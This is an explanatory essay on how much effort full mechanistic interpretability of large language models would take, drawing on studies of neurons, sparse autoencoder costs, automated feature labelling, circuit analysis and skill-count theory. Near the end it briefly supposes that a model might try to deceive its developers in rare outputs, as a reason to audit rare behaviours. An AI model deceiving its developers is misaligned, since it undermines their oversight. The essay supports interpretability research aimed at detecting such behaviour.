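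The answer also depends on what counts as one job. Cammarata describes a neuron that detected "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". He treats this as one job that grew by small steps, while a stricter judge could count two or three. He says the percentages depend on such choices and on how far one looks into weak activations.

Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, avoid some of this by looking at what a neuron adds to the model's output as well as what makes it fire. One neuron in a Llama model fires both on a prompt about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and on one about who wrote the fourth Gospel. The neuron contributes the word "John" in both cases, which explains what would otherwise look like an arbitrary mixture. Shone and Dunlap, both of Anthropic, found that a neuron contributed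 two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled. Their measure is easier to satisfy than Cammarata's, because a neuron can pass it while contributing unrelated concepts at different times.

A more practical test is whether a short description lets someone predict what a neuron will do. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) had AI agents write such descriptions for neurons in Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a mixture of experts. Given a description, a second model could tell with 95% accuracy whether a passage would activate the neuron, though the task was fairly easy because the comparison was with random text. In a harder test, the researchers switched the neuron off and replaced its strong activations with ones simulated from the description. This undid 73% of the damage that replacing strong activations could undo. Tigges and colleagues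 concede that some neurons have several unrelated functions.

There is also a theoretical reason to expect mixed neurons, even without superposition. Bricken and colleagues imagine a model with one neuron that is either on or off. The model receives four equally likely inputs, A, B, C and D, and each calls for a different next word.

1. If the neuron fires only for A, the model gets A right and has to guess among three words for the others. Its average error is ¾ × ln 3, or about 0.8.
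2. If the neuron fires for A and B, the model always has to choose between two words. Its average error is ln 2, or about 0.7.

Training favours the mixed neuron because its error is lower. A larger model has more neurons, so training pushes it less towards mixing. This fits Cammarata's observation that a neuron for cars in a small image model becomes several neurons for particular kinds of car in a larger one. But in his account, when a model has few neurons, each one groups related things, whereas A and B in this example can have nothing in common.

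Researchers haven't settled the question. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Turner, Wu and Batson, August 2026) still describes neurons as contributing to several features, with roles that change with context. According to *Media Monitor*'s (2026) summary of an MIT Technology Review article, Chris Potts of Stanford considers Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch that makes none of the underlying problems easier. Jacob Hilton of ARC wrote in response that researchers understand less than 0.01% of what goes on inside the best models. Hilton's figure is compatible with Cammarata's 90%, because researchers could know what each neuron does without knowing how the neurons work together.

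### How many neurons does one token need?

Even if most neurons are understandable, explaining one output could mean looking at a great many of them. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) are optimistic that the number is manageable. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, they found that neurons are as sparse a set of building blocks as sparse autoencoder features, and they traced circuits using neurons directly. Tigges and colleagues also found that silencing the weakest 92% of activations in the experts' neurons on each token increased the model's prediction error by only 2.9%.

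That figure comes from one model, and the number of neurons needed rises with model size. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) repeated the test on 23 open models, keeping only as many neurons as it took to stay within the same 2.9%. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons needed fell from 38% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest has 36 times as many neurons, so the number needed per token rose from about 14,000 to 286,000. The other families that don't use mixture-of-experts showed smaller increases.

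| Family | Growth in parameters | Growth in neurons needed per token | Exponent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma 3, 270M to 27B | 100 times | 20.5 times | 0.66 |
| Qwen3, 0.6B to 14B | 23 times | 6.1 times | 0.57 |
| OLMo, 1B to 7B | 7 times | 2.3 times | 0.43 |
| Granite, 2B to 8B | 4 times | 1.4 times | 0.24 |

These exponents are among the few in this field measured across models of different sizes. All are well below 1, and they vary a lot between model families. They describe how many neurons matter to a prediction, not how long a researcher would need to explain it. Most of the 286,000 neurons probably do routine work, such as handling grammar, that a researcher with a particular question could ignore. The dictionaries seem far more compact, with fewer than 300 active features, but they cover a single layer and lose much more of the model's accuracy.

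Counting neurons also leaves out some of what features were supposed to capture. If a 70-billion-parameter model held 21 billion facts, there would be about 9,000 for each of its 2.3 million neurons, too many to list in a short description of a neuron. Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get one fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, although those neurons generally represent related concepts. Someone with a correct description of every neuron would have a finite list of parts, but would still have to work out which combinations produce any particular fact.

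## What does it cost to find and explain one feature?

Estimating the total effort from a count of features requires multiplying the count by the effort each feature takes. That effort consists of finding the feature, which takes computing time to train a dictionary, and explaining what it represents. AI models now do most of the explaining, but people still have to decide how far to trust the results.

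### The computing cost of a dictionary

OpenAI measured how quickly a dictionary's error falls as its training budget grows. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling and Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders*, fitted this formula to dictionaries for one layer of GPT-4:

error = 0.09 + 0.056 × C^−0.084

The error is the share of the variation in the activations that the dictionary does not reproduce. C is the computation used to train the dictionary, as a fraction of the computation used to train GPT-4.

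| Dictionary budget, as a fraction of GPT-4's training | Error |
| --- | --- |
| One billionth | 41% |
| One hundred-thousandth | 24% |
| One hundredth | 17% |
| All of it | 15% |

The last two rows are extrapolations, because the graph behind the formula is marked only from a billionth to a hundred-thousandth. Even so, the formula shows that accuracy improves slowly with more computation. No amount removes the 0.09, and halving the rest of the error takes about 3,800 times as much. Gao and colleagues suggest that the 0.09 may partly be unstructured noise, which nobody would need to explain, or structure that dictionaries can't capture.

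The formula may not hold for other layers. In *The Geometric Wall*, Zaher, Trzaskowski and colleagues (2026) fitted a similar law to 844 dictionaries covering all 68 layers of two of Google's Gemma 2 models. How much a larger dictionary helped varied from layer to layer, and the shape of the activations predicted some of the variation. A dictionary reconstructs activations from straight directions, but models sometimes arrange related concepts along a curve or in a circle. In tests on artificial data, even the largest dictionaries had larger errors when the data was more curved. Multiplying the cost for one layer by the number of layers therefore gives only a crude estimate.

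Larger dictionaries also take more computation per feature, because they need more training data. The total computation is proportional to the number of features times the amount of data. For GPT-4, Gao and colleagues found that the data needed to finish training grew as the number of features to the power 0.65, so a dictionary with 10 times the features takes about 45 times the computation. Going from OpenAI's 16 million features to a billion would take about 900 times the computation, or 15 times as much per feature.

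The true increase could be steeper. Gao and colleagues point out that the exponent of 0.65 can't hold forever, because each feature would eventually get almost no examples to learn from. *Scaling Laws for SAE Training Data* (Koriagin, Balagansky and Gavrilov, November 2026) found that doubling a dictionary's size roughly doubles the amount of distinct data it needs, in tests with 16,000 to 128,000 features. Replaying data let them store 8 to 64 times less of it with almost no loss of quality, but it doesn't reduce the number of training steps.

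Better methods can offset some of the increase. Only 7% of the features in OpenAI's 16-million-feature dictionary were dead, compared with 65% in the largest dictionary for Claude 3 Sonnet. OpenAI therefore got 2.7 times as many live features for each feature it trained.

### Every feature in every layer

Templeton and colleagues wrote in 2024 that they were probably orders of magnitude short of finding all of Sonnet's features. They said that finding all of them in all layers would take much more computation than training the model. They called this untenable and said the field needed much more efficient algorithms.

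An actual project from the same year supports them. Google DeepMind's *Gemma Scope* (2024) provides more than 400 dictionaries, covering every layer of Gemma 2 2B and 9B, with over 30 million features. Training them took about 15% of the computation used to train the 9B model. At the same computation per feature, a billion features would take five times as much as training that model, even before allowing for the extra data that larger dictionaries need. Many of the 30 million features probably overlap, so each distinct feature took even more computation. *Locate, Steer, and Improve* (2026), a survey of the field, calls computing cost a major barrier that can limit researchers to a subset of layers or models.

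Training a single dictionary across layers can avoid learning the same feature separately in several layers. But such a dictionary connects every layer to all the later ones, so a straightforward version takes computation proportional to the square of the number of layers. In *Gemma Scope 2*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) used software that skips inactive features to make computation roughly proportional to the number of layers, though the number of parameters still grows with the square. They trained cross-layer transcoders, the kind of dictionary used for attribution graphs, only for the two smallest of five Gemma 3 models.

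Their single-layer dictionaries come in the same standard sizes whether the model has 270 million parameters or 27 billion. The larger model's dictionaries are probably less complete, because Gao and colleagues found that larger models need larger dictionaries to reach the same error. In Koriagin and colleagues' tests, dictionaries with 32,000 features explained 80% of the variation in a model with 1.7 billion parameters but 74% in one with 8 billion.

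It is unclear whether dictionaries will need more or fewer resources relative to the models they describe as those models grow. A rough calculation suggests that the ratio might not change much if the number of features grows in proportion to parameters. The 70-billion-parameter model discussed earlier has 563 times as many parameters as GPT-2 small, about 11 times the width and about 7 times as many layers.

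1. If training cost grows with the square of the parameter count, training the larger model takes about 317,000 times the computation.
2. Its dictionaries have 563 times as many features, and each direction is 11 times as long. With the same amount of training data, they take about 6,000 times the computation.
3. Each layer has about 84 times as many features, so its dictionary needs more data. With Gao and colleagues' exponent, it needs 18 times as much, and the total rises to about 108,000 times. If data has to grow in proportion to features, the total is about 507,000 times.

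The ratio of the dictionaries' cost to the model's training cost falls by two-thirds in one case and rises by 60% in the other. If the number of features grows more slowly than the parameter count, the ratio falls further. So if a complete set of dictionaries is unaffordable for a small model, it is probably unaffordable for a large one too, but growth in model size alone may not make the problem much worse.

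### How a model labels a feature

A trained dictionary is a list of unlabelled directions. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, describe a way to label them with little human help:

1. Record the activations. The researchers run the model on 10 million tokens of text and note where each feature is active.
2. Write a description. A language model reads 40 short passages in which the feature is active, with the relevant tokens marked, and describes what they have in common. For passages with phrases such as "quickly circle back" and "were forced to retreat", it wrote that the feature responds to words for movement or change, often a return or reversal.
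3. Score the description. Another model reads the description and a mixture of new passages, and predicts which ones activate the feature. The more it gets right, the better the score.

In the second step, the model's description tends to be too narrow if it is based only on the passages that activate the feature most strongly. A sample from the whole range of activation strengths gives a broader description, which can be too vague.

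The third step can reward descriptions that are too broad. Gao and colleagues mention a feature for "stop" at the end of phrases like "don't stop". The description "stop" covers every active case, but a test with few counterexamples won't show that it also covers many inactive ones. They warn that the problem gets worse in larger dictionaries, whose features are more specific.

Automatic labelling began with neurons. In 2023, OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models* reported that GPT-4 had labelled all 307,200 neurons of GPT-2 XL, the largest GPT-2 model. Just over 1,000 labels, or about 0.3%, scored at least 0.8 out of 1, and most scored poorly. GPT-4's labels were also worse than human-written ones. A year later, EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, found that models' descriptions of dictionary features were similar to human ones, though the comparison used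 only 35 human descriptions, all written by one person.

A description similar to a person's first guess isn't necessarily good. When EleutherAI had a model write new sentences to match 300 of the descriptions, a significant fraction of these led to sentences that didn't activate the feature. In a broader test on GPT-2 small, Gao and colleagues replaced every feature's activations in one layer with those predicted from simple word-pattern descriptions. At best, the model then did better than one that predicts each word from the previous word alone, but the descriptions missed most of what the dictionary had captured. Descriptions in ordinary English might do better, since word patterns can't express anything abstract.

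### From a fraction of a cent to a dollar

EleutherAI estimated in July 2024 that labelling and scoring 1.5 million GPT-2 features would cost $1,300 with the open model Llama 3.1 or $8,500 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Earlier methods would have cost about $200,000. Most of the saving comes from easier scoring tests. Instead of predicting how active a feature is on every token, the scoring model only has to judge whether a passage activates the feature, or whether the marked tokens are the ones that activate it. With Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the easier tests cut the cost of scoring a million features from $96,000 to $2,540.

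Prices haven't fallen steadily since then, because researchers pay for better models and more thorough tests. *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) reports spending about $50 on 540 features with GPT-4.1, including $45 on scoring.

The newest methods use AI agents that test and revise their own descriptions. *From Input to Output* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) presents an agent called DAFI that describes what activates a feature, what the feature makes the model more likely to write, and how the two are related. DAFI tests the first description by writing prompts that should activate the feature and near misses that shouldn't. It tests the second by strengthening the feature and checking which words become more likely. If a description fails, the agent revises it and tries again, for up to ten rounds.

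On 100 features of Gemma 2 2B, DAFI scored 91.4% for describing inputs, compared with 78.3% for SAGE, an earlier agent that doesn't describe outputs. Each used nearly 0.8 million tokens per feature. Claude Code, a general-purpose coding agent, used 13.3 million tokens per feature when Liu and colleagues set no budget. It did slightly better than DAFI on inputs and worse on outputs, though they tested it on only 25 features.

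The table converts these figures to a common unit. The price for DAFI assumes $1 per million tokens.

| Method | Cost per million features |
| --- | --- |
| Earlier methods, as estimated by EleutherAI | $133,000 |
| EleutherAI, Llama 3.1 | $870 |
| EleutherAI, Claude 3.5 Sonnet | $5,700 |
| Paulo and colleagues, descriptions without scores | $200 |
| GPT-4.1 in 2025 | $93,000 |
| DAFI | $758,000 |

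A billion descriptions would cost $200,000 at the cheapest rate, less than the $250,000 Shah allowed for one researcher-year. At DAFI's rate they would cost $758 million, or about 3,000 researcher-years. A large AI company could afford either amount, so the price of descriptions probably isn't what makes a complete explanation infeasible.

### How many labels do people have to check?

If a person spends one minute on each of a billion features, the total is 16.7 million hours, or about 8,300 researcher-years. One minute is enough to read about ten of the 40 short passages that Paulo and colleagues give their model for each feature. Reading all 40 would take about four minutes and bring the total to 33,000 researcher-years.

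Checking 0.1% of the labels, at a minute each, takes about eight researcher-years. Estimating how reliable the labels are on average takes much less. If about 5% are wrong, a random sample of 10,000 is enough to estimate the error rate to within half a percentage point, and one person can check that many in about a month. The effort needed for this estimate is the same whether the dictionary has a million features or a trillion.

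But a sample doesn't show which of the other labels are wrong. An error rate of 5% would mean 50 million wrong labels among a billion, and a single mislabelled feature for something dangerous would have a 1 in 1,000 chance of being in the 0.1% that people check. Someone who needs every label to be right must have people check them all or trust AI systems to do it. There is some evidence for trusting AI systems, because two researchers who rated 40 of DAFI's accounts of how a feature's inputs relate to its outputs agreed with the automatic judge's pass-or-fail decisions 95% and 92.5% of the time. But at those rates, a billion judgements would include 50 to 75 million disagreements.

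### Does every feature take the same effort?

Multiplying by a constant effort per feature assumes that the billionth feature takes as much work as the first. It could take less if features come in families, like the curve detectors for different angles that Olah studied. If one explanation covered 50 features on average, matching the fiftyfold saving he reported, the estimate would fall from 8,300 researcher-years to about 170. Templeton and colleagues also hope to use larger-scale structure of this kind, but relationships between features in a language model are rarely as regular as a rotation.

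Researchers and agents can also get better at the work with practice. DAFI keeps notes on what worked. After it had studied 120 features, all its descriptions passed on 92% of new features, up from 58%, and it needed fewer rounds of revision. The notes also cut token use by 14.5% on a different model. But most of the gain in the pass rate came from the first 20 features, so this looks like a one-off improvement in technique rather than a continuing decline in the effort per feature.

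Rare features take more text to explain. In Paulo and colleagues' sample of 10 million tokens, about 10% of the features in a 16,000-feature dictionary were active fewer than 200 times. In a 131,000-feature dictionary for the same model, 30% of the features were active that rarely, and half of those were never active. By the frequency rule, the rarest features in a dictionary of a billion would be active about once in a billion tokens. Collecting 40 examples of each would take 40 billion tokens, or 4,000 times the sample. One pass through the text can serve all the features, which keeps the computation per feature low. DAFI can also test words directly in short templates to find those that activate a feature, but its descriptions then score slightly lower, and a template could easily miss a feature that depends on a long passage.

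A bigger worry is that the remaining features may be harder to understand as well as rarer. OpenAI noted in 2023 that neurons could represent concepts people have no words for, and that its method worked poorly on larger models. Paulo and colleagues add that describing what activates a feature can require retracing the computation leading up to it, which may be difficult in a very capable model. Gao and colleagues found that many GPT-4 features still responded to more than one thing.

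Measurements of how dictionary size affects interpretability are mixed. *SAEBench* (2025) tested dictionaries with 4,000 to 65,000 features and found that automatic labels generally scored better in larger ones. However, in most designs, larger dictionaries also showed more absorption, in which a specific feature sometimes activates instead of a general one. For example, a feature for cities might not activate on "Paris" because Paris has its own feature, so the label "cities" would be slightly wrong in a way that is hard to notice.

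The best-known test of scaling models rather than dictionaries is *Scale Alone Does Not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models* (Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel, 2023). Participants tried to predict which images would activate individual units in nine image models. Neither larger models nor more training data made the units easier to understand, and none of the newer models did better than GoogLeNet (also called InceptionV1). This counts against Olah's view that better models have crisper features, but doesn't refute it for language models, since the test covered single units in image models rather than dictionary features.

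None of this gives an exponent for effort per feature. Constant effort per feature is a reasonable starting assumption, but it is more likely to underestimate than overestimate the effort for the rarest features, and a larger dictionary adds mostly rare ones. Better labelling models could offset this, since both OpenAI and EleutherAI found that more capable models write better descriptions.

### What a label leaves out

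Most labels describe what activates a feature, not what the model does with it. OpenAI gives the example of a neuron that is active on full stops. The label "full stops" fits this neuron, but the neuron could be making the model start the next word with a capital letter, or it could be counting sentences.

The inputs that activate a feature often differ in meaning from the outputs it promotes. Liu and colleagues examined 215 features with reliable descriptions of both, and the two descriptions didn't mean the same thing in 70.7% of cases. One feature responds to tourism and promotes the names of destinations such as Malibu. Another responds to the word "progress" and promotes British forms such as "whilst", though they couldn't establish why. EleutherAI found a feature that promotes "she" and "her" but would seem meaningless from its inputs alone, which are an apparently random mixture of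 function words and punctuation.

Even a good description of both sides doesn't show that the model relies on the feature for a particular decision. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a critical survey, points out that a feature could predict a text's sentiment, or be useful for steering it, without being what the model uses to judge sentiment. Prediction, steering and use by the model each need a separate test.

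Templeton and colleagues encountered this problem when they asked Sonnet for the capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball. The features with the largest effect on the answer, Sacramento, included ones for California and the Los Angeles Lakers, which were only the 97th and 70th most active on the prompt. Only three of the ten most active features were among the ten with the largest effect. Even with a perfect label for every feature, a researcher would still have had to switch features off one by one to find out which of them produced the answer.

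## Does effort grow with the number of distinct behaviours?

Researchers can pick one of a model's behaviours and look for the parts that produce it, instead of starting from the parts. If every behaviour needs its own investigation, the total effort is the number of behaviours multiplied by the effort per behaviour. Nobody knows either number for a frontier model, but there is some evidence on how both change with model size.

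### Completing a sentence with the right name

The best-known explained behaviour in GPT-2 small is indirect object identification. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary". In *Interpretability in the Wild*, five researchers at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, traced this behaviour to 26 of the model's 144 attention heads. Together, the heads find the names in the sentence, rule out the one that appears twice, and output the one that is left. They fall into seven classes:

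- Previous-token heads copy information about the first "John" to the word after it.
- Induction heads use that information to detect that "John" has come up before.
- Duplicate-token heads detect the same thing by looking straight back at the first "John".
- S-inhibition heads (S stands for subject) pass this on to the end of the sentence and steer attention away from John.
- Name-mover heads attend to the remaining name, Mary, and copy it to the output.
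- Negative name-mover heads push against the names they attend to, perhaps to keep the model from being overconfident.
- Backup name-mover heads take over if someone switches off the regular ones.

The researchers were surprised that switching off all three name-mover heads reduced the model's preference for Mary over John by only 5%. The drop was small because eight backup heads compensated.

The researchers tested their explanation in three ways. The first test, faithfulness, is whether the circuit can do the task alone. The circuit kept 87% of the model's preference for the right name when the researchers replaced the output of every other head with its average. The second, completeness, is whether the circuit includes everything the model uses. If it does, switching off some of its heads should affect the circuit and the full model equally. This held for heads chosen at random and for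 whole classes of heads, but a targeted search found sets of heads for which the circuit and the model differed by up to 87% of the original preference. The third, minimality, is whether the circuit needs all its heads, and each one made a difference of at least 1%.

A high faithfulness score alone is weak evidence for an explanation. A simpler circuit without the negative and backup heads came within about 3% of the full model's preference, even though its incompleteness was easier to show than the 26-head circuit's. One of the researchers later tried a stricter test, which scrambles whatever the explanation treats as irrelevant. Under this test, the 26-head circuit kept about half of the original preference on average, and 22% in a version that allowed only direct connections between heads.

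The explanation also leaves out the feed-forward networks. The model can't do the task without the ones after the first layer, but the researchers didn't study what those networks contribute. They also didn't explain why the S-inhibition heads attend where they do.

There is no published figure for the hours this took. The paper says the team skipped some checks "due to time constraints", so the work was unfinished by the team's own standards. For five people, a few researcher-months to a few researcher-years seems a reasonable guess. Part of that time went into inventing methods, as it did for the image classifier that Shah used for his estimate. Nanda, in *A Walkthrough of Interpretability in the Wild*, called the result "maybe the third example" of a well-understood circuit in a real model.

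The explanation was useful despite its gaps. Because the circuit selects the name that appears only once, adding a sentence that repeats "Mary" should cause errors. One of the researchers thought of this in about an hour, and the added sentence raised the model's error rate from 0.7% to 23%.

### The same behaviour in larger models

In *LLM Circuit Analyses Are Consistent Across Training and Scale* (2024), Tigges, Hanna and colleagues looked for circuits in Pythia, a family of open models trained on the same data. They studied four simple tasks, including name completion and choosing a later year, in models with 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. Software scored every connection in a model by importance and kept the smallest set that preserved at least 80% of the model's performance.

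For name completion, every model that could do the task used much the same algorithm. Name-mover, S-inhibition and similar heads accounted for most of the behaviour at every size, although the circuit in the 160-million-parameter model had no duplicate-token heads. Someone who understands a small model's circuit therefore knows what to look for in a large one.

Circuit size did grow with model size, with a correlation of 0.6 to 0.9 depending on the task. But a correlation doesn't give an exponent, since it would be just as high if the circuits had grown by half as if they had grown 20-fold. Extra heads that do the same jobs may also not add much work. Tigges and colleagues warn that trends may differ for more complex tasks, which small models can't do at all.

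One such task is answering multiple-choice questions. Lieberum, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *Does Circuit Analysis Interpretability Scale?*, studied it in Chinchilla, a Google DeepMind model with 70 billion parameters. Chinchilla picked the right letter for 68% of the questions in a standard test, while a version with 7 billion parameters did so for 26%, about the same as guessing. The smaller version did slightly better when the researchers scored the text of the answers instead of the letters, so part of its difficulty was matching an answer to its letter. The researchers studied only this matching step, not how the model determines which answer is correct.

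The usual methods for finding components worked without much trouble at this size. Of the model's 5,120 attention heads and 80 feed-forward networks, 32 heads and 13 feed-forward networks accounted for 80% of the direct push towards the correct letter. In GPT-2 small's name-completion circuit, three heads play the corresponding role. That is an 11-fold increase in heads for about 560 times as many parameters, which would mean the number of heads grows as the parameter count to the power of about 0.37. This estimate is rough because the tasks and the cut-offs for including a head differed.

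Working out what the heads represent was much harder. The most interesting ones attend to the letter of the correct answer, and Lieberum and colleagues guessed that they track something like "the second item in a list". If so, the heads should work with any labels. But when they replaced A, B, C and D with random letters, their simplified version of the heads recovered only a third to a half of the effect. Their explanation was therefore partial, and it covered only the last stage of the circuit. They call the manual work "very labor intensive" but don't say how many hours it took.

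So the number of components in a circuit seems to grow much more slowly than parameter count. Each component could still take longer to analyse in a large model, but none of these studies measured that time.

### Do different behaviours share circuits?

Explaining a thousand behaviours could take much less than a thousand times the effort of explaining one if they use the same parts of the model. Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2023), in *Circuit Component Reuse Across Tasks in Transformer Language Models*, tested whether different tasks share parts in GPT-2 Medium, the next size up from GPT-2 Small. They first found the name-completion circuit again in the larger model. Then they studied a task that looks quite different, in which the prompt lists three coloured objects and asks for the colour of one.

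The most important heads for the two tasks numbered 32, of which 25 (78%) were important for both and only three were specific to the colour task. If effort depended only on the number of new heads, the second behaviour would take about a tenth as much work as the first. But researchers would also have to check that the shared heads do the same job in both tasks.

The S-inhibition heads were also active on the colour task, but they spread their signal over all the colours and so didn't help. When Merullo and colleagues adjusted four heads to make the circuit behave more as it does on the name task, the model's accuracy on colours rose from 49.6% to 93.7%. This is strong evidence that the two tasks use some of the same components.

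But they chose the colour task because they expected it to need similar steps. They note that the circuit for choosing a later year has essentially no overlap with the one for names. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026), which reviews this research, concludes that researchers shouldn't assume that reuse will or won't occur in a new setting.

Sharing would lower the exponent only if behaviours in larger models shared more of their parts. If it saved the same fraction of the effort in every model, it would lower only the base.

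### Training a model to have smaller circuits

The size of a circuit also depends on how developers train the model. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained models at OpenAI in which most parameters are zero. In the sparsest models, only about one parameter in 1,000 is nonzero. Each neuron then has few connections, which makes the model less likely to spread a concept over many neurons.

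The researchers compared a sparse model with an ordinary one that predicted text equally well, on 20 simple tasks in the programming language Python. One task was to close a piece of quoted text with the same kind of quotation mark that opened it. The circuits in the sparse model were about 16 times smaller on average. Models of equal ability can therefore differ greatly in how hard their behaviours are to explain, and extrapolating from size or ability alone would not predict this difference.

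The paper also gives a rare figure for human effort. The researchers spent "roughly a researcher-day" interpreting each of three circuits by hand. At that rate, one person could explain 250 behaviours a year, and a million behaviours would take 4,000 researcher-years. But these circuits were among the simplest-looking, they came from small models built to be readable, and software had already removed most of the irrelevant parts.

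The small circuits may not fully explain how the model does the tasks. *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* reproduces the main result but points out that similar pruning methods can get good performance on image tasks out of networks with random weights. Pruning could therefore produce a neat circuit that the original model doesn't use. Gao and colleagues have two good replies. Removing the circuit from the full model badly damaged its performance on the task. They also explained another circuit as tracking brackets by averaging over the text, and correctly predicted from this that the model would fail on very long lists. Ordinary models of similar ability failed in the same way.

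Nobody can currently apply this method to a frontier model. Sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as ordinary ones of the same ability. A sparse equivalent of a $100 million model would therefore cost $10 billion to $100 billion, or as much as 40,000 to 400,000 researcher-years at Shah's $250,000 each. The researchers also had trouble keeping models interpretable beyond tens of millions of nonzero parameters. They hope instead to build readable models up to the level of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, and to look for the same patterns in larger models. They have also tried linking a sparse model to an ordinary one, so that changes to a readable part of the sparse model carry over to the ordinary one, but the results are preliminary.

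Follow-up work suggests that sparse training also makes individual parameters easier to interpret. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026) reports that a substantial fraction of the nonzero parameters in such models can be explained individually, which isn't true of ordinary models.

### How many skills fit in a model?

*The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling* (Michaud, Liu and colleagues, 2023) presents the best-developed theory of how many things a model can do. The theory aims to explain why average error falls smoothly as models grow, even though some abilities appear suddenly. It proposes that models learn separate skills, called quanta, and that the smooth curve averages over many small jumps. A skill can be anything from a stored fact to a method for adding numbers.

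The argument goes as follows:

1. Rank all the skills by how often they help to predict text. The skill at rank k helps in a share of cases proportional to 1 ÷ k^(1 + α), where α is a positive number. Common skills help very often, and there is a long tail of rare ones.
2. A model learns the most useful skills first. Once it has learned n of them, its remaining avoidable error comes from the skills beyond rank n and is proportional to n^−α.
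3. Suppose that every skill takes up the same number of parameters, C. A model with N parameters then has room for about this many skills:

n ≈ N ÷ C

4. Avoidable error is therefore proportional to N^−α, which is the kind of curve that researchers observe.

If this is right, the number of skills is proportional to parameter count, so counting behaviours gives the same answer as counting parameters. If C is 50,000, the size of the circuit Olah described, and each skill takes one researcher-year, a model with 200 billion parameters again takes four million researcher-years. Total effort is still proportional to N if the skills differ in size, as long as a skill with twice as many parameters takes twice as long to explain.

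The evidence for the theory is suggestive but not strong. It works well on an artificial problem with 500 separate subtasks, which networks learned roughly in order of frequency. For language, Michaud and colleagues measured an α of 0.083 from the errors of six Pythia models, though a seventh, larger one didn't fit the curve. They then grouped 10,000 predictions from the smallest model by which parameters each depended on. The group sizes fell off with an exponent of about −1.24 instead of the expected −1.08, which is within their margin of error of at least 0.2. Tigges and colleagues found that Pythia models of different sizes learn a given task after reading about the same amount of text, which adds some support.

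The amount of training can also limit how many skills a model learns. In the theory, the number learned grows as the number of training steps raised to the power 1 ÷ (1 + α), or about 0.92. *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) finds that the theory usually underestimates how quickly error falls during training, and proposes an alternative in which the number of skills is proportional to the number of steps. For extrapolation, it hardly matters whether the exponent is 0.92 or 1.

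Other assumptions matter more. Michaud and colleagues say their riskiest is probably that everything a model learns comes in discrete pieces, since most predictions improve gradually as models grow. They also treat skills as independent, though some probably build on others. C probably varies between models too, because newer models seem to fit more ability into each parameter.

But many of the skills may be stored facts, which software might be able to list. The number of skills that people must investigate separately could then grow much more slowly than N.

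### Where does one behaviour end?

Any count of behaviours depends on where one ends and the next begins, and researchers have no agreed rule for this. The boundaries are unclear even for name completion. The Redwood team found that GPT-2 small preferred the right name in 99.3% of cases, but *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) puts its accuracy at about 80%, perhaps because the scoring differed. *GPT-2 Sometimes Fails at IOI* reports running the model on all 9 million sentences that fit one type of template from the original study, and the model failed for a significant share of the names, including Lisa. A full explanation of the behaviour should presumably cover these failures, but the 26-head circuit describes how the model succeeds on average.

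Defining a behaviour too narrowly is just as easy. In *Mechanistically interpreting time in GPT-2 small*, Gould, Ho and colleagues studied how the model continues "If today is Monday, tomorrow is". Two attention heads are responsible for most of this behaviour, and the findings also apply to months and numbers, so days, months and numbers could count as one behaviour or three.

How finely we divide behaviours doesn't have to affect the total effort. Someone who counts one behaviour as three should find that each takes about a third of the effort. The estimate goes wrong when it multiplies the effort for a broad behaviour, such as name completion, by a count of much narrower ones. Multiplying a researcher-year by the number of skills in the quantization model may well make this mistake, because one of those skills could be as small as a single fact.

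The theory could in principle settle the boundaries between skills, since each skill is supposed to be a separate module. But Michaud and colleagues had to choose how many groups to sort the predictions into, so the 400 groups in their main examples don't measure how many skills there are. Many of the groups made sense, such as one for continuing a sequence of numbers. However, the method assumes that each prediction depends on a single skill, which they consider unlikely.

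### The long tail of rare behaviours

An explanation that covers most of a model's output can still leave out most of its abilities. Lucius Bushnaq, an interpretability researcher, argues that destroying 95% of GPT-2's circuits might change its output a lot, while destroying 95% of GPT-4's might not, because the remaining 5% could be enough to get many of the most common predictions roughly right.

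We can quantify this with the quantization model. The table shows the share of predictions for which a model has the relevant skill, both with all its skills and with only the most common 5% of them. The α of 0.083 is measured, but the numbers of skills are hypothetical.

| Skills in the model | Covered by all skills | Covered by the top 5% | Share of coverage kept |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1,000 | 46% | 31% | 67% |
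| 1 million | 70% | 61% | 88% |
| 1 billion | 83% | 78% | 94% |

As Bushnaq suggests, losing 95% of the skills does less damage in a larger model. Someone who had explained the top 5% of a billion skills could account for 94% of the predictions the model's skills cover, with 950 million skills still unexplained. Each halving of the uncovered share of predictions takes about 4,200 times as many skills. These numbers are rough, because they extrapolate from six fairly small models to much larger ones. But any long tail produces the same general pattern, and so does the frequency rule for features.

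Someone looking for dangerous behaviour can't ignore rare behaviours, because a model might try to deceive its developers in only a tiny fraction of its outputs. Gao and colleagues suggest saving effort by explaining a model only on a narrow set of important inputs, such as those involving deception or refusals. That would help with rare behaviours that researchers already know to look for, but not with ones nobody has thought of.

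### Behaviours that few people can follow

Multiplying by a fixed effort per behaviour also assumes that new behaviours are no harder to explain than old ones. The Redwood team could write down a three-step method for name completion that any reader can follow, then look for heads that carry out each step. Frontier models can do research-level mathematics, where only a few specialists might understand a correct answer, let alone guess how the model reached it. Lieberum and colleagues couldn't fully describe what the heads were tracking even when the model only had to choose between four letters.

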